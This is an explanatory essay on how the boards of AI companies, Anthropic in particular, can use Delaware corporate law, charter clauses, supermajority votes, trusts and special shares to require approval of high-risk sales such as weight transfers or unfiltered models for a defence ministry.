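# How Boards Can Restrict High-Risk Sales at AI Companies

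## How an AI company decides whom to sell to

A board of directors is the small group of people who hold final authority over a company. Most boards choose the chief executive, set the broad strategy, approve a few very large transactions, and leave selling to the staff. At a company that sells advanced AI, this means an employee can sign a contract that gives a customer a dangerous capability without any director seeing it. To prevent this, the company can adopt rules that send certain sales to the directors before anyone signs, and it can give the directors or some other body the power to refuse.

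How much such a rule achieves depends on what would happen without it, which is largely a matter of Delaware corporate law. That law governs most large American companies, including Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

### From stockholders to salespeople

Stockholders own a company's shares and elect its directors. The directors appoint and supervise the senior executives. The executives hire everyone else and sign contracts in the company's name, or authorise their staff to sign. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board must either manage the business or direct the people who do. If a meeting has a quorum, a majority of the directors present can decide for the whole board, unless the company's own rules require more votes. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason. If a special class of shares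 elects a director, the holders of that class have this power instead.

A board may direct a company's management instead of managing the company itself, so it can delegate nearly all of the work. Chancellor Allen of Delaware's Court of Chancery observed in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) that directors never consider most of the decisions a company makes. The law requires their authorisation only for the most significant acts, such as mergers, changes to the capital structure or the basic business, and the choice and pay of the chief executive. An ordinary contract with a customer does not require it.

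AI companies now have too many customers for their boards to review each one. Anthropic reported on its share-offering website that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. A board that reviewed each of those accounts once a year would have to review nearly fifty every working day.

Still, contracts that no director reads can have serious consequences for a company. Caremark was a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Its staff signed consulting and research agreements with doctors, some of whom prescribed its products, and federal prosecutors charged that some of the payments were illegal inducements. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and had to pay a total of about $250 million. During the investigation, management began requiring regional officers, rather than the board, to approve every contract with a doctor.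 The directors received reports on the compliance programme, but Allen thought it unclear whether they knew the details of the payments, and he did not fault them for it.

### What counts as a high-risk sale

A high-risk sale is a contract that gives a customer AI access or capabilities with a serious chance of grave harm to people outside the deal. The buyer and the seller can protect their own interests when they agree the price and the terms, but outsiders take no part in the negotiation. Economists call costs that fall on such people externalities. When Anthropic announced its unusual governance structure, it gave factory pollution and the national security risks of weapons manufacture as examples, and argued that the usual rules of corporate governance protect the public less well as these costs grow.

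Whether a sale fits the definition depends on the customer and on what is being sold. AI companies sell several kinds of products and services, which differ mainly in how much control the seller keeps afterwards.

Most customers buy standard access. They send requests over the internet to a model running on the seller's or a cloud provider's computers, and broadly the same rules apply to everyone. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, prohibits customers from using the company's models to design weapons or to track people without their consent. Anthropic's staff monitor use and can suspend an account. A seller has a fair chance of noticing misuse and can then cut the customer off, though the customer may do harm first.

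Some customers get access with use limits removed. The seller can relax the contract terms, the technical safeguards that block certain outputs, or both. Anthropic lets users who work on cybersecurity or the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. It also reserves the right to write special terms for some government customers if the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". That could mean the judgment of a safety team, the chief executive or the board, and the difference affects how much control the board has over these sales. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives the example of foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected government bodies, for whom the bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance stay in place.

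A customer may instead pay for a custom model, which the company trains further on the customer's material or to follow different rules about what to refuse. This is harder to undo than a change to the contract terms, because a model trained to comply with some kind of request will keep complying until somebody retrains it.

When a model is installed on the customer's own systems, the seller can no longer see how it is used. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which it had moved to a classified network, was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, researchers from Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, were to share the machine. This may well have been a sensible sale to a careful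 customer. But a seller cannot monitor a classified network as it does ordinary traffic, so it has to do most of its assessment of possible misuse before it signs the contract.

The most extreme kind of deal is a transfer of model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that make it work. A customer who holds the weights in usable form can run the model without the seller, copy it, and retrain it to drop its refusals. A clause that lets the seller terminate the contract then gives little protection, because the seller can no longer cut off the customer's access. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of Anthropic's charter as of October 2026, the trust that elects most of the company's directors must be notified before the company transfers a sufficiently capable model.

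### A sale is not a release

Much of the public discussion of who can restrain an AI company concerns decisions to release new models. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, an internal group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, can halt the release. Stokel-Walker found Anthropic's arrangement less clear. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told him that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for management to defer to the board on such questions.

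These facts about releases are useful, but they don't show who can turn away a customer. People reviewing a release ask what could go wrong when many users have the model with its safeguards on, while those reviewing a sale have to ask who the customer is, what it wants the model for, and which safeguards the contract removes.

A model can do well on one review and badly on the other. Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in software, and testers approve its release because filters block requests to exploit them. The company later sells the same model, without the filters, to an intelligence agency that wants to break into journalists' phones. The testers never approved the unfiltered model, but a committee that can only halt releases cannot stop this sale, because it involves no new release. Conversely, a company can keep a model from the public on safety grounds and still sell access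 to a few chosen customers. Whether that is wise depends almost entirely on who they are.

Whoever has the power to choose directors can influence sales over time by picking people who will ask about them, but that power does not bring any particular contract before the board.

### An offer from a defence ministry

A hypothetical case illustrates these distinctions. A company has seven directors: two founders, one investor and four people appointed by a trust with no financial stake in the company. Some months ago, after testing, the company released its best model to the public with safeguards on. A defence ministry now offers $2 billion a year for that model, provided that the company removes its usual terms restricting weapons and surveillance uses and switches off the filters that enforce them. In this example, the contract would be legal.

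The board in this example follows the pattern of Anthropic's. According to loops, Anthropic's board before its stock market listing had two founders in seats elected by the common stockholders, one director elected by investors, and four seats for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of them vacant in October 2026. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts who can elect a majority of the board. Since the listing in November, the trust has still named four of the seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker, while the founders control the vote on the other three.

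A contract worth $2 billion a year would be welcome but not vital to a company as large as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, so the contract would add about 3% to a year's sales at that pace. It would add nearly 30% at a company a tenth of the size, which would probably weigh the deal differently.

If the company has no special rule, the executive in charge of government sales negotiates the terms, the lawyers check them and the chief executive signs. A prudent chief executive would probably tell the board about a contract this big. Many boards also require executives to bring them any deal above a set dollar limit. But such a limit applies to this offer only because of its price, and the ministry could ask for the same model on the same terms in a $20 million pilot that fell below the limit. The four directors named by the trust might then learn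 of the deal from the newspapers. They could still order the executives to get out of it, but the company would already be legally bound.

### What the law asks of the seven directors

If the offer does reach the board, directors must decide on it in keeping with their fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit and not their own. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to the subject, divides this duty into loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, free of personal interest. Care means getting the information that matters to a decision and examining it critically.

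Courts defer to directors when enforcing these duties. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and in good faith, so long as most of them had no conflicting interest in it. Judges review how the directors reached the decision, not its merits. Allen wrote that a judge's belief that a decision was "stupid" or even "egregious" is no ground for holding the directors liable if they followed a rational process or tried in good faith to advance the company's interests.

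So the seven directors can turn down the $2 billion. If they read the terms, question the safety staff, take legal advice and then refuse, a stockholder who sues over the lost revenue will almost certainly lose. The same rule protects the directors equally if they take the same steps and accept the deal, which is a problem for outsiders worried about the sale.

Directors of a conventional company are also limited in the reasons they can give for refusing a sale. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), they may consider other people's interests only as far as doing so benefits stockholders financially. The board could properly refuse a sale because a scandal would drive away staff and customers, but not solely because strangers would suffer. This limit may matter little in practice, since directors can usually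 find a financial reason for caution and courts seldom question it.

The law sometimes requires a board to refuse a sale. Directors may not have the company break the law for profit, so they would have to refuse the contract if it violated export controls. Allen's ruling added a duty to try in good faith to set up a reporting system that brings legal and business problems to the board's attention. But he left the level of detail to the directors' judgment, and he thought only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would make them liable. A board could meet that standard without ever seeing a list of sensitive customers, and neither duty does much to prevent a sale that is lawful but dangerous.

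Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which follow somewhat different rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit stated in the charter, the company's founding legal document. Anthropic gives its public benefit in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. If the company in the example is a PBC, its directors can openly refuse the ministry for the sake of people outside the deal, without having to justify the decision as good for profits.

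The statute requires directors to weigh the interests but does not dictate the result, so serious danger does not by itself oblige them to refuse a sale. A safe harbour in the same subchapter treats directors as having done their duty if they were informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved the decision. Owning shares does not by itself make a director conflicted for this purpose, so the founders and the investor could vote for the contract and keep the protection.

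The first court decision on these duties came in July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, whose law firm also advises Anthropic, explains that the case arose from a financing that would raise investors' share of a PBC's stock from about 25% to nearly 85%. The court held that PBC directors selling control need not simply seek the best value for stockholders, because their role is to balance stockholders' interests with those of others. It then applied the safe harbour and dismissed the claims. It also read the exception about sound judgment as covering only corporate waste, roughly giving the company's assets away for nothing. A contract worth $2 billion a year is nowhere near that. But the plaintiffs complained about money, not harm to outsiders, so the decision is only indirect evidence of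 how a court would treat a dangerous sale.

Such a case may never arise, because few people could bring it. Under the statute, people harmed by a PBC's conduct cannot sue its directors for failing to balance their interests. Only stockholders can, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. An activist fund could afford the stake, but it would then have to overcome the safe harbour. Anthropic, itself a PBC, made much the same point when it set up its trust, saying that PBC status allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public.

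## Charter rules that require board approval

If the company in the example wants its directors to see the defence ministry's offer before anyone signs it, it has to put that requirement in writing. Lawyers call this a reserved matter, which is a category of decision that management may not take without the approval of a named body. The company could put the rule in an internal policy, a board resolution, the bylaws (company rules that rank below the charter), an agreement with a stockholder, or the charter itself. Where it puts the rule determines who can cancel it when a $2 billion offer arrives.

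### Where to write the rule

The table runs from the instrument that is easiest to undo to the one that is hardest.

| Instrument | Who can undo it |
|---|---|
| Management policy | The executives, at any time |
| Board resolution | A majority of the directors at a meeting with a quorum |
| Bylaw | The stockholders and, at most large companies, the directors as well |
| Stockholder agreement | The company and the stockholder, acting together |
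| Charter clause | The directors and the stockholders, each by a separate vote |

Google's pledge on weapons was a management policy. In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles that listed uses the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles.

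In February 2025 Google published a new version without the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google did not need a stockholder vote to make the change, and employees who had relied on the pledge had no legal way to stop it. Executives can drop a policy like this whenever they want, and they are most likely to do so when the customers it excludes have a lot to spend.

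A board resolution is a little stronger, because executives cannot repeal it. But a majority of directors can, even at the meeting where they approve the sale. Bylaws have a similar weakness. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, stockholders can always change the bylaws, and the charter may give directors the same power. If the charter does, a bare majority of directors could repeal a bylaw that required a larger vote and then approve the sale by an ordinary majority, unless another rule prevented this.

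A company cannot cancel a stockholder agreement on its own. But the stockholder can release the company from it, perhaps in exchange for payment, and such agreements often lapse once the stockholder has sold most of its shares.

To amend the charter, the directors must first pass a resolution declaring the change advisable, and then holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must approve it. Open Casebook, a collection of law teaching materials, describes charter limits as effective constraints because neither the board nor the stockholders can remove them alone. Charters are also public, so outsiders can find out whether a clause exists and notice if it is removed. For *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, AI Lab Watch got the company's charter and its earlier versions from the State of Delaware, but could not get the agreement that governs the company's Long-Term Benefit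 Trust.

This ranking assumes that stockholders are independent of the board. If two founders hold most of the votes and get on well with the directors, they can amend the charter quite easily, and an agreement with a stubborn outside stockholder might be harder to escape than a charter rule.

### What the Delaware statute allows

A rule that requires board approval for certain sales needs no special legal permission. Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law already puts the business under the board's direction, so the directors are keeping a decision they would otherwise have delegated. Legal difficulties begin when the rule restrains the directors as well as the executives, by requiring more than a majority vote, giving some directors extra votes, or requiring the consent of someone outside the board.

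Under section 141(b), the charter or bylaws may require approval from more than the usual majority of directors, which is called a supermajority requirement. Section 102(b)(4) confirms that a charter may set such a requirement for any corporate action. For a high-risk sale, the charter of a company with seven directors might require approval from five.

Section 242(b)(4) makes such a requirement hard to remove. When a charter requires a greater vote than the Delaware Code does, the company can alter or repeal that requirement only by the same greater vote. If four of the seven directors want the ministry's contract and cannot persuade a fifth, they cannot simply delete the clause, because deleting it also takes five directors and then a stockholder vote. The statute does not require the greater vote to adopt the clause, so four directors and a majority of the shares could adopt a rule that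 four directors could not later remove. The protection covers only charter provisions, not supermajority rules in the bylaws.

Section 141(d) allows a charter to give some directors more votes than others, on every matter or on particular ones. The four directors named by the trust in the example could have two votes each on high-risk sales and one vote on everything else. Unequal votes can also favour management. According to loops, before Anthropic's stock market listing, its chief executive could break a tied board vote as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. A chief executive with that power would usually vote to sign a contract he had negotiated himself.

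Some less prominent provisions also affect how a rule works. Under section 141(c), a board can set up a committee of one director and give it nearly all of the board's powers. A rule that requires only "board approval" might therefore let one person, possibly the chief executive, approve a sale. Directors can approve a decision without a meeting only if they all consent under section 141(f), so any one of them can force a discussion by refusing. Section 102(d) allows a charter provision to depend on facts outside the charter, including a decision by a person or body, if the charter clearly explains how those facts operate. A company could therefore make its review trigger, the written condition that sends a sale to the board, depend on its safety test results.

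### The Moelis litigation

A consent right lets its holder veto a decision by withholding approval. Until recently, it was unclear whether a board could grant a broad set of these rights by contract. The leading dispute arose at Moelis & Company, an investment bank. In April 2014, the day before its shares began trading, its founder, Ken Moelis, signed an agreement that required the board to get his prior written approval for eighteen kinds of decision. These included borrowing more than $20 million, adopting the annual budget, replacing senior officers, and signing or materially changing any "Material Contract". About ten years later, he still had all eighteen vetoes, though he owned roughly 6.5% of the equity and controlled 40.4% of the votes.

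A pension fund that owned shares sued the company. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) of the Court of Chancery held that the approval requirements violated section 141(a). Every contract limits what a board can do, but Laster distinguished this agreement from an ordinary loan or supply contract because it set up the company's internal government. The only parties were the company, the founder and entities he controlled, the agreement was not part of a commercial deal, and the board could not end it. He then applied a 1956 case's test of whether an arrangement substantially removes the directors' duty to use their own best judgment. Quoting a law professor's statement that "the power to review is the power to decide", he rejected the company's argument that a veto left the directors free to manage.

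The judge ruled only on the eighteen requirements taken together, and left open whether a smaller set would be lawful. A veto confined to high-risk sales would have been much easier to defend. He also pointed out that Moelis could have had most of what he wanted by putting it in the charter. Even after the listing, the board could have issued him a single special share with similar powers, and its terms would have become part of the charter.

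Delaware's legislature responded later in 2024 by adding section 122(18) to the Delaware Code, which lets a company agree with a current or prospective stockholder not to take specified actions, or to take them only with the approval of named persons or bodies. The board decides the minimum the company must receive in return. A provision is unenforceable if it conflicts with the company's charter or would be unlawful if the charter contained it. If an AI company's trust holds even one share, the board could now sign a contract giving the trust a veto over specified sales, without asking the other stockholders to vote.

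The company won its appeal in January 2026. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the court reversed Laster because the fund had sued too late, nine years after the company disclosed the agreement. The delay would not have mattered if the terms had been void, meaning that they never had legal effect. The court held that they were at most voidable, because the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter. It did not decide whether the agreement had violated section 141(a), a question that section 122(18) has made much less important for new agreements with stockholders.

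### Whether directors can bind their successors

An older objection to reserved matters is that directors must judge each decision on the facts at the time, so one board should not be able to decide for a later one. This objection applies wherever the company writes the reserved matters down.

The objection has little force against a rule that merely requires approval. If the charter requires five of seven directors to approve the ministry's contract, no director has promised to vote either way. The directors use their judgment on a contract they might otherwise never have seen. The supermajority requirement does prevent four willing directors from approving the contract on their own, but the statute expressly allows that.

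A flat ban, such as a charter clause forbidding any transfer of model weights, takes a choice away from future directors, but section 102(b)(1) allows a charter to limit directors' powers if the limit is not contrary to Delaware law. FindLaw's *Jones Apparel*, an article about a 2004 case on this point, quotes an older Delaware Supreme Court ruling that stockholders may use the charter to depart from judge-made rules if they do not violate a statute or settled public policy. Laster gave two examples of clauses that fail this test, one giving directors permanent tenure and one letting only holders of 25% of the stock inspect the company's records. He also noted doubts about clauses that interfere with the board's part in mergers and charter amendments, where the statute prescribes a sequence of steps. The statute prescribes no such steps for customer contracts, so a limit on those looks fairly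 safe.

In June 2026 the Court of Chancery went further in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance*. According to LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026), the judge concluded that the Moelis appeal had "implicitly rejected" the idea that boards have a core of power no charter may regulate. If that is right, a charter could validly give even a trust a veto over sales. But the court made the remark while approving a settlement, and it also said the appeal's effect on disputes over section 141(a) would be hard to predict.

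The practical objection is stronger than the legal one. Today's directors cannot know which products will be dangerous in three years or which emergencies will arise. A cyber-defence agency in the middle of an attack, for example, might need a model without its usual filters within hours. This uncertainty is a reason to require board approval for such sales rather than ban them. Directors can meet by telephone, and a board that takes the rule seriously could decide on a request the same day.

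### Investors already do this

Investors in private companies have long used reserved matters to protect their money. The National Venture Capital Association, an American trade body, publishes model documents that many start-ups adopt with few changes. Its model charter requires the consent of the preferred stockholders, usually the venture investors, before the company dissolves or issues shares that rank ahead of theirs. Its model investors' rights agreement lists other decisions that need the vote of a director the investors chose, including changing the company's main business and selling or licensing important technology outside the ordinary course of business.

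Transferring model weights to one customer might well count as licensing important technology, but a large contract for standard access would not, because selling access is an AI company's ordinary business. The list also has no item for danger to outsiders, understandably, since investors wrote it to protect themselves.

According to loops, earlier Anthropic charters required the approval of either 61% of the directors or the investors' director for certain matters, which the company listed in an unpublished agreement. The investors' director therefore could not block a matter that 61% of the directors approved. The charter in force in October 2026 no longer had this requirement, though loops thought that the director probably kept some powers under another unpublished agreement. AI Lab Watch found that an earlier Anthropic charter also required the approval of 75% of the board and large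 majorities of stockholders to change the provisions on the company's trust.

Charter rules that require a special vote on certain decisions are ordinary. It is harder to find someone who will insist on the vote. An investor with a veto over new debt will follow the company's borrowing closely because its own money is at stake. But a review of high-risk sales mostly protects people who have no connection to the company and may not know that a sale is under discussion.

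### A model clause

A clause for the seven-member board in the example might read as follows.

> (a) The Corporation shall not enter into, renew or materially amend a High-Risk Sale unless at least five directors have approved that sale at a meeting, after receiving a written assessment from the Corporation's most senior safety officer. (b) A High-Risk Sale is an agreement by which the Corporation, or any company it controls, (i) transfers the weights of a Covered Model, (ii) supplies a Covered Model whose safeguards against use for weapons, surveillance or cyberattacks have been removed or weakened, or (iii) installs a Covered Model where the Corporation cannot monitor its use. (c) A Covered Model is one that the Corporation's published safety framework places in either of its two highest risk categories. (d) The board may not delegate this decision. Every High-Risk Sale must provide that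 it has no effect until the board has approved it under this Article. (e) No change to any part of this Article, whether by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise, shall take effect without the approval of at least five directors.

The clause has no dollar minimum, so it would cover the ministry's $20 million pilot as well as the full contract. It would also prevent a one-member committee from approving either.

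Paragraph (c) is probably the weakest part of the clause. The statute allows a charter to rely on an outside document, but whoever can rewrite the safety framework can then narrow the clause without amending the charter. If executives move a model down one category, its sales no longer need approval. The drafters could tie the clause to the framework as it stood on the day of adoption, but AI capabilities grow so fast that nearly every product might need approval within a year or two. The directors would then face thousands of approvals and would look for a way to give them in bulk. Letting a supermajority of the board approve changes to the categories might be the best compromise, though it would add to the directors' work.

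Somebody also has to notice that a deal falls within paragraph (b). Whether a change has "weakened" a safeguard is a matter of opinion, and a sales executive who honestly thinks it hasn't won't send the contract to the board. The seller also doesn't control a cloud provider that resells its models, so the clause doesn't cover the provider's contracts with its own customers unless the seller's agreement with the provider includes the same condition.

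If management ignores the clause and signs, the ministry may still have an enforceable contract. A company is often bound by an officer who appeared to have authority to sign, even when he had none. The Delaware Supreme Court's ruling in *Moelis* suggests that an act within a company's power but without proper authorisation is voidable, which the Delaware Courts opinion in *Goosehead* describes as effective for the time being but open to challenge. Similarly, under Section 124 of the Delaware Code, a contract is not invalid merely because the company lacked the power to make it. A stockholder can ask a court to stop performance, but the court can set the contract aside only if all the parties are before it and it thinks this fair. It may also order compensation for losses, though not for expected profits. Paragraph (d) therefore makes approval a condition of the contract itself, so that a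 customer that has read and signed it can hardly argue that it thought the officer's signature was enough.

Paragraph (e) deals with two ways around section 242(b)(4). The section protects the provision that requires the greater vote, but it may not cover a definition in a neighbouring paragraph. The company might also merge into a new one whose charter lacks the clause, which is why paragraph (e) mentions mergers. Laster cited two old cases in which a Delaware court blocked a charter amendment that cancelled preferred stockholders' unpaid dividends, but later let another company reach much the same result through a merger.

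The clause does not require directors to refuse a sale. If five directors read the assessment and approve the ministry's contract, they have complied with the clause, and the business judgment rule protects their decision.

### Who could take the company to court

A charter clause that nobody can enforce is not much better than a policy. The balancing duty of a PBC's directors is close to unenforceable, since only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over it, and directors who breach it face little personal risk. Under section 365(c) of the Delaware Code, if a director without a conflict of interest fails to balance properly, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on personal liability, unless the charter provides otherwise. Since a charter can also excuse directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, they would usually pay nothing.

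A specific approval clause is easier to enforce than the balancing duty. Section 111 lets the Court of Chancery hear suits to enforce a charter, and the ownership threshold applies only to suits over the balancing duty, so a stockholder with a single share could probably ask the court to block a sale that the board had not approved. The court would have to decide whether five directors voted for the sale at a meeting, which is much simpler than deciding whether they gave enough weight to the safety of people outside the company.

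The plaintiff must learn of the sale in time to challenge it. The pension fund in Moelis lost because it waited nine years to challenge an agreement that had been public from the start, but a customer contract may never become public. Stockholders can ask to inspect a company's records, but they need some reason to suspect a problem. Contracts for classified work will be especially hard to trace.

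The other route is an oversight claim of the kind Allen described in *Caremark*. Patrick Meson, a corporate lawyer, traces how Delaware courts have made these claims somewhat more promising since 1996. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court treated a failure of oversight as a breach of loyalty, which a charter cannot excuse. In 2019 it allowed a suit against the directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to the Boeing board's oversight of aircraft safety in 2021, and in 2023 it held that senior officers have a duty of oversight too. Directors may not simply wait for management to mention a risk that is central to the business.

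Misuse of its models is plausibly as central a risk to an AI company as contamination is to a food company, so a board with no process for learning about dangerous customers would be taking a legal risk. But plaintiffs would still have to show bad faith and meet Allen's high bar. *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), by the law firm Akin Gump, adds that AI lacks the settled rules that define the minimum required of directors in other fields.

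Oversight claims are also better suited to law-breaking than to harm that breaks no law. Food and aircraft makers work under detailed safety laws, so directors who ignore safety are usually ignoring legal duties as well. If an AI company's directors knowingly approve the sale of an unfiltered model to a ministry that may lawfully buy it, a court would most likely see a business decision that turned out badly. The model clause could change this a little. Directors who knew that executives were signing high-risk sales without approval, and let them continue, would be disregarding a binding rule of their own company, which looks much more like bad faith.

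### Rules from outside the company

Governments have begun to ask for board oversight of AI risks, though so far in general terms. Developers can voluntarily sign the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories are to make somebody responsible for overseeing severe, large-scale risks, and the code suggests the board in its supervisory role or another suitable independent body. The code also lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure, but only as a way to introduce a risky model gradually, and it does not require directors to review any particular customer. The Act also exempts AI systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the ministry's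 contract could well fall outside it.

The main US instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. None of the steps announced so far requires a board to approve a sale.

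The auditors could still end up checking sales. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a control can be as simple as a rule about who must approve which contracts. Financial auditors already sample transactions to check that the right people authorised them. If a company had the model clause in its charter, a safety auditor with access to its contracts could check high-risk sales the same way and find an unapproved one that stockholders would never hear about.

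## Trusts, foundations and special shares

The model clause would send the ministry's contract to the board, but five willing directors could still approve it. A company that does not want to rely on future directors can give some power to a body outside the board, such as a trust, a nonprofit foundation or a government. The body often holds this power through a special share, which carries a specific governance right but usually no claim on profits.

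News reports tend to say that such a body controls the company or can stop it. That can mean at least five different things, some of which would do little to keep the company from accepting the ministry's $2 billion.

### Five powers an outside body can hold

The most familiar power is appointing directors. In the example, the trust named four of the seven. If those four hear about the contract in time and agree with one another, they can vote it down. The trustees cannot tell them how to vote, because directors owe their duties to the company, not to whoever appointed them. Trustees who dislike the result can only replace the directors. The Delaware Code lets stockholders act by written consent instead of at a meeting unless the charter forbids it, so a trust that owns the only share of its class could remove them in an afternoon. Finding a good replacement willing to join a board in the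 middle of a dispute would take longer, and the executives may have signed the contract by then.

A notice right entitles the body to hear about a decision in advance. Suppose the company must tell the trustees about the ministry's contract thirty days before signing. The trustees can then question the four directors they appointed, press for a board meeting, or start looking for people to replace those directors. Notice is most useful to a body that also has some other power, because a body with only a notice right can do no more than object, and a confidentiality agreement may keep it from objecting in public.

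A right to be consulted is a little stronger, because the company must ask for the body's opinion before deciding. If the trustees write that the ministry is likely to use the model against journalists, the seven directors can still approve the contract, but they can hardly claim later that they weren't warned. They will probably consider the warning more carefully if they have to answer it in writing.

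A consent right, like the vetoes Ken Moelis held, lets its holder block a decision even when the board is unanimous. The US government got rights of this kind through a single special share when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025. U.S. Steel's charter now requires the consent of the president or his representative before the company moves its headquarters, shifts production abroad or takes certain other steps. That September the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after the commerce secretary told its chief executive that the government would use its veto. A charter could give a trust the same kind of right over high-risk sales, but the trustees would need the time and staff to judge them.

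With a power to order a halt, unlike a consent right, the sale goes ahead if the holder does nothing. A part-time committee with this power therefore has to find out about the ministry's contract by itself and act before the ministry starts using the model. But it can also step in later, such as when it learns a year into the contract what the ministry is really doing. The company might then owe the ministry damages for breach, so a company that creates this power should also put a term in its contracts that lets it suspend service on the holder's order.

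### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of stock. The table is based on the company's October 2026 prospectus, with some details from Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General stockholder matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
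| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |

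The Class F and Class T percentages apply to different votes, so they cannot be added together. The founders' 50.1% applies to matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The Class T share has no vote on those matters, and in return the founders have no vote on the trust's four directors.

Stockholders do not vote on customer contracts, so the Class F share would not directly decide the ministry's offer, but it does affect the rules that govern such offers. The founders alone now hold the stockholder majority needed for an ordinary charter amendment. If Anthropic's charter sets no higher threshold, the trust's four directors and the founders could adopt something like the model clause without the support of any public investor. The public investors could not adopt the clause or prevent its repeal against the founders' wishes.

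The founders can keep their hold on the company while owning little of it. According to Lichtenberg, each has about 240 million Class A shares, and 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, so the seven together own roughly 10%. Each could give away 98% of those shares and keep a say over the Class F vote. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to cast it, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. The Class F share disappears once the founders' jointly owned company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

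After that, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Stockholders angry about a refused contract would then need more than one annual meeting to replace all the directors they elect, and they would have no vote on the trust's four directors.

### What the trust can do about a sale

Lawyers call the Long-Term Benefit Trust a purpose trust, meaning that its trustees serve a stated purpose, essentially Anthropic's own public benefit, instead of named beneficiaries. The trust's share of the board grew in steps. Morley and colleagues explained in 2023 that the trust would at first appoint one of five directors and eventually three. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave the trust's appointees a majority.

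The trust's appointees soon lost their majority on the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, leaving the vacancy that loops noted in October. The remaining three faced three other directors and the chief executive's tie-breaking vote. If the ministry's offer had come that summer, they could not have blocked it by themselves at a full meeting, even by all voting no. A trust whose only power is to appoint directors needs to fill vacancies promptly.

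The trust's right to notice before the transfer of a sufficiently capable model comes from the pre-listing charter, which gave it the same right before a transfer of a majority of the shares. loops presumed that the right was meant to let the trust act through its directors. Commentary on the charter that replaced it has focused on voting power, and it remains unclear whether the new charter kept the notice duty.

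Even if it did, it might not cover the ministry's contract. Handing over the weights would surely be a transfer. Installing the model on the ministry's classified network probably would be too, if the ministry controls the computers. But if the ministry sends its requests to Anthropic's servers and Anthropic switches off the filters, the model stays where it is. The company could make that sale without notifying anybody, although it might be just as dangerous.

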